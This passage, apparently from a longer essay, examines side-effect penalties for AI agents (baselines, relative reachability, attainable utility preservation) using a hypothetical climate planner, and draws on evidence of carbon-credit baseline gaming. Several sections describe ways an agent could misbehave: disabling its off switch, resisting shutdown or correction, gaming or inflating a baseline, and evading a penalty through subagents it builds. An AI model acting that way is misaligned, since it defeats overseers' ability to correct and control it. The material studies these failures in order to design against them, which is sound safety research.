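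A plain stepwise comparison misses slow harm, however. If the agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the agent pays for that action. By the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase as well. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run two simulations forward, one from the state after the action and one from the state without it, with the agent idle in both. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, and the agent pays for the difference. (Whether an agent actually gives in to any of these incentives also depends on the deviation measure.)

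### The same baselines for a planet

A climate planner switched on today would start with CO2 at 425 parts per million, shrinking glaciers and bleached reefs. If that starting state is the baseline, repairing existing damage counts as a deviation and is penalized, while leaving it in place is not. Designers can exempt the CO2 reduction itself, but they would then also have to exempt cooler summers, recovering reefs and everything else people wanted from lower CO2.

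Farmers clear land, cities spread and poor countries build power stations whatever the planner does. A planner that loses reward for any departure from today's world has a reason to stop these changes. Stopping some of them might look like good climate policy, but the planner would have the same reason to stop a country from building hospitals.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the planner had done nothing. Using it avoids counting hospitals built by other people as the planner's side effects, but nobody can observe it. A programmer can rerun a simulated restaurant of a few dozen squares with the agent idle, whereas modellers of the Earth have to estimate decades of weather, politics and invention that never happened.

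It isn't clear which world to estimate for the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed one in which nobody ever turned the system on, while Krakovna and colleagues later used one in which the agent is present but does nothing. These worlds could differ because a government might pass a carbon tax if it had no AI planner, but not if it had one and was waiting for its advice.

Offsetting can also happen on this scale. Suppose a planner is rewarded for low emissions until 2050 but penalised for its impact until 2100. The baseline world is hot in 2080, so after its last reward the planner can reduce its penalty by letting the warming return. The penalty also encourages desirable repairs, such as replanting trees the planner cleared for a wind farm's access road, because they too bring the world closer to the baseline.

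Stepwise inaction works poorly as a comparison case for any programme that has to keep going. In solar geoengineering, for example, aircraft put reflective particles into the stratosphere. After twenty years of flights, doing nothing for a year means grounding the aircraft. The particles soon fall out, and the warming they were masking returns quickly, an effect known as termination shock.

An agent that does nothing matches the stepwise baseline exactly, so it can stop the flights without penalty. If the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, the agent is penalised for each year it continues them, because a cooled planet differs greatly from the rapidly warming one in the baseline. People who judge such a programme year by year can make the opposite mistake. Each year's flights appear to prevent a shock that only earlier flights made possible, so even a programme that should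 never have begun will look necessary every year.

Designers could instead define inaction as "keep flying at last year's rate". Krakovna and colleagues' framework allows this, since inaction can mean following any chosen policy. Stopping abruptly would then count as the drastic step it is, but phasing the programme out would also reduce the agent's reward, while continuing it indefinitely would carry no penalty. Once a programme is under way, every definition of inaction favours some course of action.

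Slow effects are also harder to handle. One earlier method compares the two simulated futures at a single later moment, which takes little computation but misses any effects after that. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step. For CO2, whose effects last for centuries, a planner would need the longer comparison and a simulator people could trust over that period.

### The reference years for a cooler planet

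Researchers who simulate solar geoengineering usually choose a past or near-future period and try to keep the climate as it is in that period. Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024), in *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, used a climate model in which a control program adjusts sulphur dioxide injections at four latitudes each year to keep temperatures at a target. They defined 1.5°C of warming as the model's average temperature for 2020–2039. The average for 2000–2019 gave a target of 1.0°C. They intended a third set of simulations to target 1.5°C too, but ran it at the 2015–2035 average, which was 1.37°C. Moving the reference period about five years earlier lowered the target by more than a tenth of a degree.

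The main comparison covers geoengineering programmes that start in 2035 or 2045 and aim for the 2015–2035 temperature. In both cases, average global rainfall drops below its 2015–2035 level, whereas without geoengineering it rises. The cooled world is therefore slightly drier than the world of 2015–2035, and drier by a larger amount than the warmer world that would otherwise exist in the same years.

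The baselines disagree more sharply about the tropical rain belt, which drifts south in the simulations without cooling and stays roughly in place with it. The programme leaves the belt alone if the comparison is with 2015–2035, but moves it from where it would have been if the comparison is with the same year without cooling. A farming region to the south might have gained rain from the drift, so its people could fairly say either that they had lost something or that nothing had happened to them.

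Brody and colleagues' results show that "no change in rainfall" means little unless the speaker says what the comparison is. They didn't test how the choice of years affects an overall verdict on solar geoengineering, so the size of that effect remains open. The reference period also hides some harm. If warming had already damaged a country by 2015–2035 and the programme kept it in that condition, the country would count as unaffected.

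### What happens when a baseline is worth money

Carbon crediting has tested baselines for more than two decades, though people rather than AI systems have gamed them. A project earns one credit for each tonne its emissions fall below a baseline, and it sells the credits to companies or governments that want to count the cut as their own. Estimates of the cut usually deduct leakage, meaning emissions that the project has pushed elsewhere.

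Suppose a factory would have emitted 95 tonnes without credits. Its owner claims that it would have emitted 120, and it then emits 90. The regulator issues 120 − 90 = 30 credits for a real cut of 95 − 90 = 5 tonnes. If the buyers use the credits to emit 30 tonnes more than they otherwise would have, total emissions rise by 25 tonnes. With an honest baseline of 95 tonnes, the factory would have earned 5 credits and total emissions would have stayed the same. Total emissions would fall only if some buyers treated the credits as a donation and cut their own emissions anyway.

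The factory's owner earns as much by raising the baseline by a tonne as by cutting emissions by a tonne. An optimizer scored on the same difference between baseline and actual emissions would choose whichever took fewer resources, if it could influence the baseline at all.

Inflating the baseline was very cheap for two industrial gases. One was HFC-23, a waste product from making a refrigerant, which over 20 years warms the planet about 12,000 times as much as the same mass of CO2. Destroying it cost less than €1 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. A plant that made more waste gas could destroy more of it and claim more credits.

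Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent gas, SF6, under Joint Implementation, a United Nations scheme for industrialised countries. Yeo (2015) reported in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that SF6 waste at one plant rose from a historical rate of 2 percent to 16.9 percent after crediting began. If production otherwise stayed the same, only about 12 percent of that plant's credits represented gas it would have made without the credits. Davis (2015) explained in *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds* that three plants removed safeguards from their crediting methods in 2011 and then increased waste-gas production to unprecedented levels.

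The plants did destroy the gas, so the damage to the climate came from the buyers, as in the factory example. To prevent such damage, the scheme required the host country to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) explains this rule. In the example, the host country would cancel 30 allowances for a cut of 5 tonnes and have to find the other 25 tonnes elsewhere. But Russia and Ukraine, which issued 90 percent of the credits, had far more allowances than emissions and could cancel them without cutting anything. The paper estimates that the whole scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

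The committee that supervised Joint Implementation didn't dispute the findings. Its vice-chair told Carbon Pulse that the study covered the part of the scheme that host countries ran without international oversight (*Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, 2015). That part had issued 97 percent of the credits. In 2011, the committee had recommended bringing the whole scheme under international oversight.

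The evidence is more mixed for the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the parallel scheme for developing countries. Two HFC-23 plants produced less waste gas when the rules barred them from claiming credits, which is about as close to a controlled test as this subject offers. But *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) found that uncredited real cuts nearly equalled the excess credits, so the CDM projects had little net effect on emissions. That finding is an average across 19 projects, which don't include the Russian plants, and it doesn't remove the incentive to produce extra waste gas.

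### How many credits reflect real cuts

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which together cover about a fifth of all credits issued. They included only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the project, a randomized trial or the same factory's earlier record. For each type of project, they divided the likely real cut by the number of credits issued:

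| Project type | Share of credits reflecting real cuts | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Waste gas made without an incentive to make more |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Similar forest outside the projects |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Earlier waste rates and standard values |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Published data on stove and fuel use, and one randomized trial |
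| Wind power in China | 0% | Wind farms built without credits |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% | Similar forest outside the projects |

Of the 972 million credits covered, about 812 million probably don't represent real cuts. That leaves roughly one in six, close to the 5 in 30 in the factory example.

Some of the zeros may be small real cuts, because Probst and colleagues entered zero where the underlying studies found no statistically significant cut. The HFC-23 figure rests on only a few plants. On the other hand, the true share could be lower than the estimate, because the calculation does not account for forests that later burn or cuts that two parties both count.

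The cookstove trial shows how different a measured baseline can be from an assumed one. Researchers in India randomly chose 96 of 187 households to receive an efficient stove and found no significant difference in firewood use between them and the other 91. Four in ten of the households with a new stove kept using the old one, and some may have cooked larger meals.

Landowners in the American forests could earn credits without inflating anything. California's rules often set the baseline at the average carbon stock for that forest type in the region. Owners whose land already held more than the average could enrol it, collect credits and carry on as before. Coffield and colleagues (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, note that projects also gained from being located where the regional average was a poor match for the local trees. Badgley and colleagues,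 in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, used a more ecologically detailed average and estimated that 29 percent of the credits they analysed were excess.

This kind of gaming may be the most relevant to AI. A planner that can't change the baseline can still choose where to act. Even without false data, a search over millions of sites for the highest score will tend to find the places where the baseline is most wrong.

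### The dispute over tropical forests

The longest argument concerns REDD+ projects, which sell credits for protecting tropical forest. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Forest loss was lower than in comparable areas for 36 of them, but the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Nine large issuers account for most of the excess, and without them the ratio falls to about 4.

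The projects' developers picked "reference areas" and used past clearing there to predict what would happen to the project's forest. These areas tended to be easier to reach and less forested than the project areas. For one project in Peru, the average travel time was about 14 hours in the reference area and more than 25 in the project area. Developers could also choose among several approved methods of forecasting from past clearing.

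Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to separate the causes of the gap between claims and independent estimates. The choice of reference area explained roughly 57 percent of the gap, and the forecasts about 78 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the projects' own satellite maps showed less clearing than public ones, which narrowed the gap. They warn that this division is very uncertain.

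In January 2023, Verra, the non-profit organisation that certified these projects, had criticised the earlier evaluations. It argued that two studies led by Thales West chose comparison areas using superficial features such as slope and distance from a state capital, left out local farming, trade and technology, and so compared threatened forests with safe ones. In its *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* (2023), Verra added that one of these studies covered only 24 of its 93 registered projects. Verra viewed a third study, led by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño, more favourably, and pointed out that it found 47 percent less deforestation in the projects' first five years. That finding is compatible with heavy over-crediting, since a project can slow deforestation and still claim several times more credits than it should.

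The omitted drivers were a serious objection, because nobody can list every reason why one valley loses its forest and another doesn't. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) asked how strong a missing driver would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The 23 projects they could check had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the new estimates supported, though five had claimed less than they achieved. A hidden driver as influential as travel time to the nearest urban centre, the strongest factor they had measured, would explain the excess claims of five others. A driver three times as influential would still leave the excess claims of six projects unexplained.

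Industry critics had also said that public satellite maps miss deforestation. In the project areas, Swinfield and colleagues found that the public map they tested showed more deforestation than the projects' own maps, with a median of 0.26 percent a year against 0.17. They couldn't repeat the check in the reference areas because the projects hadn't published those figures. The two 2026 papers share several authors and some data, so they aren't fully independent. Even so, their evidence against Verra's main objection is stronger than Verra's evidence for it, at least for the portfolio as a whole. Estimates for a single forest remain unreliable. For 26 projects that two research groups had both evaluated, Probst and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.4 between the results.

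### Setting and auditing a baseline

Verra has since introduced a new forest method, VM0048, under which independent data providers estimate deforestation for a whole country or state and assign each project a share according to local risk. Calyx Global, which rates carbon credits, estimates in *VM0048 after two years* (2026) that 15 existing projects in Brazil would receive about 40 percent fewer credits on average. Calyx notes that developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare and monitor their own forest losses.

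The new baselines still rely on past averages, which critics say exaggerate future clearing where deforestation is already falling. Verra replies in *On Today's Release of New CCQI Scores for REDD Credits* that deforestation doesn't decline without investment and that a new baseline every six years will pick up any trend. Swinfield and colleagues would rather measure comparison forests after the fact, because clearing in places without projects has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent.

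The United Nations has chosen a deduction for its new market under the Paris Agreement. UN Climate Change's *Key Rules Agreed for Credible Climate Project Crediting under UN Carbon Market* (2025) gives the example of a baseline set 10 percent below business as usual and requires a further reduction of at least 1 percent over time. Carbon Market Watch's *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025), a campaign group's comment on the draft, called the proposed reduction too low. In the factory example, a 10 percent deduction lowers the claimed baseline from 120 to 108, so the owner still receives 18 credits for a cut of 5. It would take a deduction of about 21 percent to reach the true baseline of 95.

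A body that gains nothing from a high score should set the AI planner's baseline and publish it, including what "doing nothing" means, before the planner proposes any action. The planner's own forecasts can't serve as the baseline, because it could raise its score as much by predicting a worse future as by bringing about a better one. The body should also check whether the planner's chosen sites differ from the average that the baseline describes.

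The baseline data should come from years before anyone knew those years would be used to set the baseline. Some HFC-23 producers raised their output during 2001–2004, the period that set their baselines. If the planner acts only in some places, the body can match each site with similar untouched ones and measure both over the same years. An action that changes the whole climate leaves no untouched sites for comparison. The best substitute is to run several climate models without the action and report the range of results next to data from a named reference period, so that readers can see where the two disagree.

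The auditor shouldn't depend on the project for its fee. Under Joint Implementation, projects chose and paid their own auditors. Carbon Pulse reported that the firm with the most clients had approved implausible claims in 77 percent of its sampled projects, compared with 12 percent for the other firms, and that its share of the work grew as credits were issued faster. An auditor of an AI planner should recalculate the effects from data the planner didn't supply, test how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the result, and correct earlier scores when the baseline proves wrong.

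Even a better baseline needs a firm date from which projects must use it. Calyx Global found that several forest projects had requested verification early enough to avoid Verra's new risk maps for another round. Probably none of the four that had applied in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia will use the maps this time.

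## Measuring how much else has changed

Once designers have chosen a baseline, they need a number for how far the world has moved away from it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most published proposals:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

The state of the world at time step t is s_t, and b_t is the baseline state at the same step. R_spec is the reward the designers wrote down, such as one point per tonne of CO2 removed. As before, d is the deviation measure and λ, which is zero or more, is its weight. The agent tries to maximise R, which is R_spec minus λ times d. If λ is 20, a plan that earns 10 points with a deviation of 0.3 has an R of 4. A plan that earns 7 points with a deviation of 0.05 has an R of 6, so the agent prefers it.

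The two best-known deviation measures compare what the agent could still do from each state, rather than counting everything that differs. A count would give a box pushed across a room the same score as a box permanently wedged in a corner.

### Relative reachability

One early measure was how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a single irreversible change makes the baseline unreachable and puts the measure at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. A climate planner would probably reach the maximum within days, and the measure would then give it no reason to avoid further side effects.

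Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the world could be in. For any two states x and y, let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the fastest route. Then reach(x, y) = γ^N, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, and reach(x, y) is 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The deviation is the average loss of reach compared with the baseline:

d_RR(s_t, b_t) = (1/n) Σ max(reach(b_t, x) − reach(s_t, x), 0)

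The sum runs over all n possible states x. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and the agent's actions have made three unreachable. With γ = 1, those three count 1 each and the others count 0, so the deviation is 3/10 = 0.3. With γ below 1, the deviation also includes delays. If γ is 0.9 and a state that was two steps away is now five steps away, its reachability falls from 0.81 to 0.59, which adds about 0.02 to the average.

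The exact calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other state, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is not tractable beyond small grids. Even a very crude description of a planet, using twenty quantities with ten levels each, has 10²⁰ states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. The agent only has to remain about as able to achieve them as it would be if it did nothing. In its averaged form, the measure is:

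d_AUP(s, a) = (1/m) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here m is the number of auxiliary goals, a is the action being considered, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. If an action shifts these values by 0.2, 0 and 0.4 on three goals, compared with doing nothing, the deviation is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The 2019 version divides the summed shifts by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

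If AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, which is to be in that state, it is almost the same as relative reachability. The main difference is that relative reachability counts only losses, whereas AUP also counts gains. Counting gains matters when people are about to shut an agent down, because the agent then can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, and disabling the off switch makes it more able to achieve nearly all of them. A measure that counts only losses wouldn't penalize the agent for disabling the switch.

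Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains as well as losses, which is a drawback for a planetary goal. If one plan raises the harvests a region can attain by 0.3 and another lowers them by 0.3, AUP gives both plans the same penalty. Counting only losses would avoid penalizing the beneficial plan, but it would also remove the penalty for resisting shutdown.

### Tests in worlds of a few dozen squares

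Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent with each pairing of baseline and measure. Two of their four worlds were the sushi and vase belts described earlier. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal, and an agent that takes the shortest route pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. In the fourth, the agent can disable its own off switch. The results are averaged over 20 runs and given on a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible.

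| World | Pairings that failed | Pairings that did well |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | Relative reachability or AUP with the starting state | Every measure with inaction or stepwise inaction |
| Vase belt | Most measures with inaction | Every measure with the starting state or stepwise inaction |
| Box | Difficulty of return, with every baseline | Relative reachability and AUP, with every baseline |
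| Off switch | Loss-only measures with inaction | Measures that also count gains, with inaction |

Relative reachability and AUP did best overall when paired with the stepwise inaction baseline, though the researchers had no results for it in the off-switch world. An agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so those two worlds test whether a penalty causes new problems. Only the box world clearly tests whether a penalty prevents damage. The researchers also tuned the weight λ separately for each pairing and world, using a performance score hidden from the agent, which nobody could do for a planetary planner.

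Turner and colleagues' five worlds were similar. The agent earned 1 point for finishing its task and lost 2 hidden points for the side effect. The researchers drew 30 auxiliary goals at random and compared AUP with versions that differed in one design choice:

| Agent | Crate in corner | Bumping a person | Off switch | Vase belt | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
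| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The table shows the effect of these design choices more than it shows which measure is better. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's settings. The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test.

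Surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough. Wedging a crate in a corner rules out every state in which the crate is somewhere else, and a random goal is likely to assign some value to those states.

### A larger world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward doesn't depend on the green patterns around it, which it can easily destroy. The paper measures side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have existed without the agent.

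The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network on what it saw to compress each view into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal, because goals drawn at random over so many states would have been too hard to learn. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, and then learned its real task under the penalty.

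| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

The method was sensitive to its settings. In separate runs on the first task, the agent kept 98 percent of the reward with about half the side effects. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut its reward from 30.9 points to 12.1, and at a λ of 5 the agent stopped moving. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one cut the reward to 0.2, although extra goals had helped in the small grids. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. A planetary planner would presumably need far more than eight auxiliary goals.

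A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more damage than AUP in two of the three tasks where little changed on its own, but the agent earned less reward. In the task where cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The Earth resembles this task much more than the other three.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP from games to language-model agents. It replaces the Q-values in AUP's penalty with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts λ after each outcome.

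### An objective that arrives later

These experiments don't explain why preserving abilities that nobody asked for should protect what people want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their method pays the agent a bonus for the tasks it could still complete. Leaving out a scaling factor, the bonus is:

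β Σ F(i) · min(V_i(s_t), V_i(b_t))

F(i) is the probability that people will ask for task i, and β sets the importance of future tasks. V_i(s) is γ raised to the number of steps that task i would take from state s. The minimum limits the bonus to what would have been possible by default, so the agent gains nothing by taking someone's sushi to keep sushi-related tasks possible. When each action has only one possible result, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

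The researchers compared the future-tasks method with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. That bonus protected a vase but failed whenever the task required something irreversible, such as collecting coins that then disappear. The future-tasks method avoided every side effect in the worlds where the researchers could calculate it exactly. For a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation cut side effects from 3 per run to about 1.

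Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli state the problem more generally in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022). A person knows the true objective, while the agent has only a list of possible objectives and their probabilities. At a random later time, the person reveals the true objective, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can. The question is how the agent should behave until then.

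They prove that the best policy balances the reward expected across the candidates now against the agent's ability to achieve each of them once it learns the truth. If the person has a fixed chance p of revealing the objective at each step, the agent should act as if each state s were worth:

(1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average value attainable from s)

Suppose an agent can clear a forest for energy crops but can't regrow it. People are equally likely to want the crops, worth 12 points a year, or the forest, worth 10 points a year while it stands. On average, clearing earns 6 points a year and waiting earns 5, but waiting keeps both options open. If γ is 0.95 a year, the average value attainable is 214 points with the forest standing and 120 without it. The formula then favours waiting unless people will take more than about 95 years, on average, to reveal the objective.

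The account therefore gives a planetary agent a good reason for caution, provided correction comes soon enough. It also assumes that people can eventually state their whole objective correctly and that the agent can't delay this. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that values its own future abilities might prevent people from correcting it.

They tested AUP against this standard in two of the earlier grids, revealing the objective at step 10. Over 1,000 random objectives, AUP beat an unpenalised agent 78 percent of the time in the crate world but only 49 percent in the world with a pedestrian. They don't know why the second result was weaker, and they haven't proved that AUP solves the problem they define.

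### The requested change and its consequences

Restoring pre-industrial CO2 levels would change almost everything a deviation measure could track. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, to separate intended effects from side effects. A large enough reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs it requires, while the small gain from walking through a vase instead of around it doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

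Subtracting λ times the deviation from the agent's score stops working when the intended effect is much larger than the side effects. Suppose a careful method of restoring the atmosphere earns 30 points with a deviation of 0.6, nearly all of it from the lower CO2. A careless method earns 33 points with a deviation of 0.65. The careful method is worth carrying out only if λ is below 50, but the careless one scores higher whenever λ is below 60. So no value of λ makes the agent choose the careful method.

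Designers therefore have to exempt the requested change, and exempting the CO2 figure alone isn't enough. Lindner and colleagues attribute the problem to rewards that mention only the task, even though people often want a task done for its consequences. But exempting every consequence of lower CO2 goes too far. Many crops grow faster in air with more CO2, for example, so some farmers would lose part of their harvest, and the account would omit that loss.

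An agent should also be able to undo some of its own effects. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. The paper therefore returns to a baseline of inaction from the start, which brings back the incentive to undo the task itself.

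Krakovna and colleagues propose countering that incentive by continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm, and that it gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. A climate planner rewarded for every year of low CO2 would continue to have a reason to avoid shutdown for centuries.

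Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph instead. Anything that follows from reaching the goal counts as a result of the task, and the agent must not undo it. The agent may put right everything else, such as the open door. For a planetary goal, this would separate damage from the method, such as forest cleared for energy crops, from the effects of lower CO2. It would also stop the planner from helping farmers whose crops grow more slowly, because their loss follows from the goal. They leave open how to draw the line for tasks that earn reward gradually, as most climate tasks do.

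Designers could instead make two comparisons. The first would compare the plan with a world where CO2 falls equally fast by some reference method, which isolates the effects of the planner's choice of method. The second would compare that reference world with one where CO2 doesn't fall, which gives a list of consequences that people could sort into wanted and unwanted. Both comparisons need a model that people trust. Some effects also depend on the method and the lower CO2 together, so they wouldn't divide neatly between the two comparisons.

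Even a butterfly can eventually change the weather, so a measure that compares individual days penalises almost every action heavily. If designers lower λ until the agent can act, the penalty may no longer be enough to prevent serious harm. Lindner and colleagues favour an earlier proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities, such as the chance of a hurricane with and without the plan. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that did this, but climate scientists already do something similar when they run a model many times and compare the averages.

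### Rainfall and random goals

Even a good comparison of probabilities requires someone to choose what to compare. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The same kind of penalty would discourage an agent from removing CO2 as a by-product of other work.

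Random auxiliary goals avoid this choice in a small grid because the grid contains few things they could depend on. In SafeLife, a random goal made directly from the screen, without the trained network, reduced side effects substantially in only one of the four tasks. A random goal defined over satellite images would probably depend mostly on clouds and seasons. Its value might hardly change if the monsoon moved 200 kilometres, even though millions of farmers would lose their crops.

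Turner and colleagues add that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. Climate interventions often have distant effects. For example, cooling one hemisphere can shift rainfall in the other.

Averaging can also hide a serious loss. In the example with three goals, the shifts of 0.2, 0 and 0.4 gave a deviation of 0.2. Adding seven goals that the action doesn't affect reduces it to 0.06, although no one is better off. A planner with a thousand auxiliary goals could make one of them impossible and add only a thousandth of that goal's value to its deviation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback.

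In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues speculate that a few goals related to the task would work better than random ones in more complex settings. For a climate planner, these might include growing rice in a particular delta or supplying a city with drinking water. One such goal covers many harms. Drought, salt and flooding all make rice harder to grow, for example, so designers needn't anticipate each one. But someone still has to choose the goals. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers would again have to specify what they value, which is the problem the penalty was meant to ease.

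### Other people's options

A measure of side effects can use the right goals and still give the wrong answer if it measures the agent's ability to achieve them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. This makes little difference in a small room, because a broken vase is useless to everyone. But a planner that floods a valley and its town for a reservoir loses very little ability if it could later drain the valley and rebuild the town, however many people have had to leave. The penalty for such damage shrinks as the planner becomes more capable.

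A planner might also avoid the penalty by delegating. Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization* points to research on how subagents can get around current impact measures. For instance, a planner could keep its own abilities close to the baseline while a second system it had built changed the world.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure how much a person's actions influence what happens next. They trained an assistant to increase one user's influence in a grid with movable boxes, and tracked the influence of a bystander whom the assistant's reward left out. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions.

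Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures can miss this kind of loss, because a state can remain reachable even when the bystander's own actions no longer bring it about. On a larger scale, a village that lost its rain might still have enough food, but only because the planner sends it. A measure of whether food is available would show no loss, although the villagers could no longer feed themselves.

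Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a direct remedy in *Be Considerate*. Their agent receives extra reward according to how well others can expect to do in the world it leaves behind. These others can be people or natural processes such as climate and waterways. Designers can count the average outcome, the worst-off party or only the losses. Suppose three regions each start with prospects of 10, and a plan changes them to 16, 12 and 4. The average rises to 10.7, but the worst-off region falls to 4. If gains don't count, the average falls to (10 + 10 + 4)/3 = 8, so the plan counts as harmful.

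The agent needs estimates of what other people value and how well they would do in each possible state. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has these estimates and that other people follow fixed habits, but real farmers would switch crops or move away. In the basic version, the agent receives the extra reward only when it finishes, but a planetary programme may have no end. Another version adds a share of other people's expected reward at every step.

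*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a side-effect penalty with a reward for others' well-being. In one grid, a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them only by smashing it. With the penalty alone, the agent protected the vat and so rescued the person in only 0.3 percent of runs. With both terms, it rescued them in 99.8 percent, and in a similar grid with nobody trapped it left 99.2 percent of the vats intact. The agent could learn that vats are bad for people because it could get stuck in one itself, but an AI planning for the climate has no comparable experience of hunger to learn from.

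Penalties for harming others have also had some effect on language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one software team and may break the work of another team that isn't present. When the agents were penalised for harming the absent team, the rate of harm from risky favours fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also did fewer of the favours requested, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5. The researchers had already identified this harm, so the result doesn't show that a general measure would find harms nobody had listed.

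*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and makes people's long-term ability to pursue their own goals the AI's main objective. So far the evidence comes from a gridworld and from analysis of simple situations. The paper predicts that such an AI would ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes, but might sometimes refuse to let people pause it. The AI might also shift power from some people to others, or from one period to another, when doing so raises the total, so a planner with this objective could still take rain from one region if another gained enough from it.

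## Pricing, capping or ranking side effects

Once a planner has estimated how its actions would change forests, harvests and rainfall, people have to decide how heavily those changes should weigh against the target. They can put a price on each harm, set a limit on it, or rank it above or below the target.

A shadow price puts a monetary value on harm and adds it to the cost of a plan. The planner then accepts any harm priced below the money saved by causing it. Similarly, an AI agent with an impact penalty weighted by λ accepts any side effect whose weighted penalty is smaller than the reward gained. Pricing requires assuming that people know the rate at which they would trade forest for carbon, and that a large enough gain can make up for any loss.

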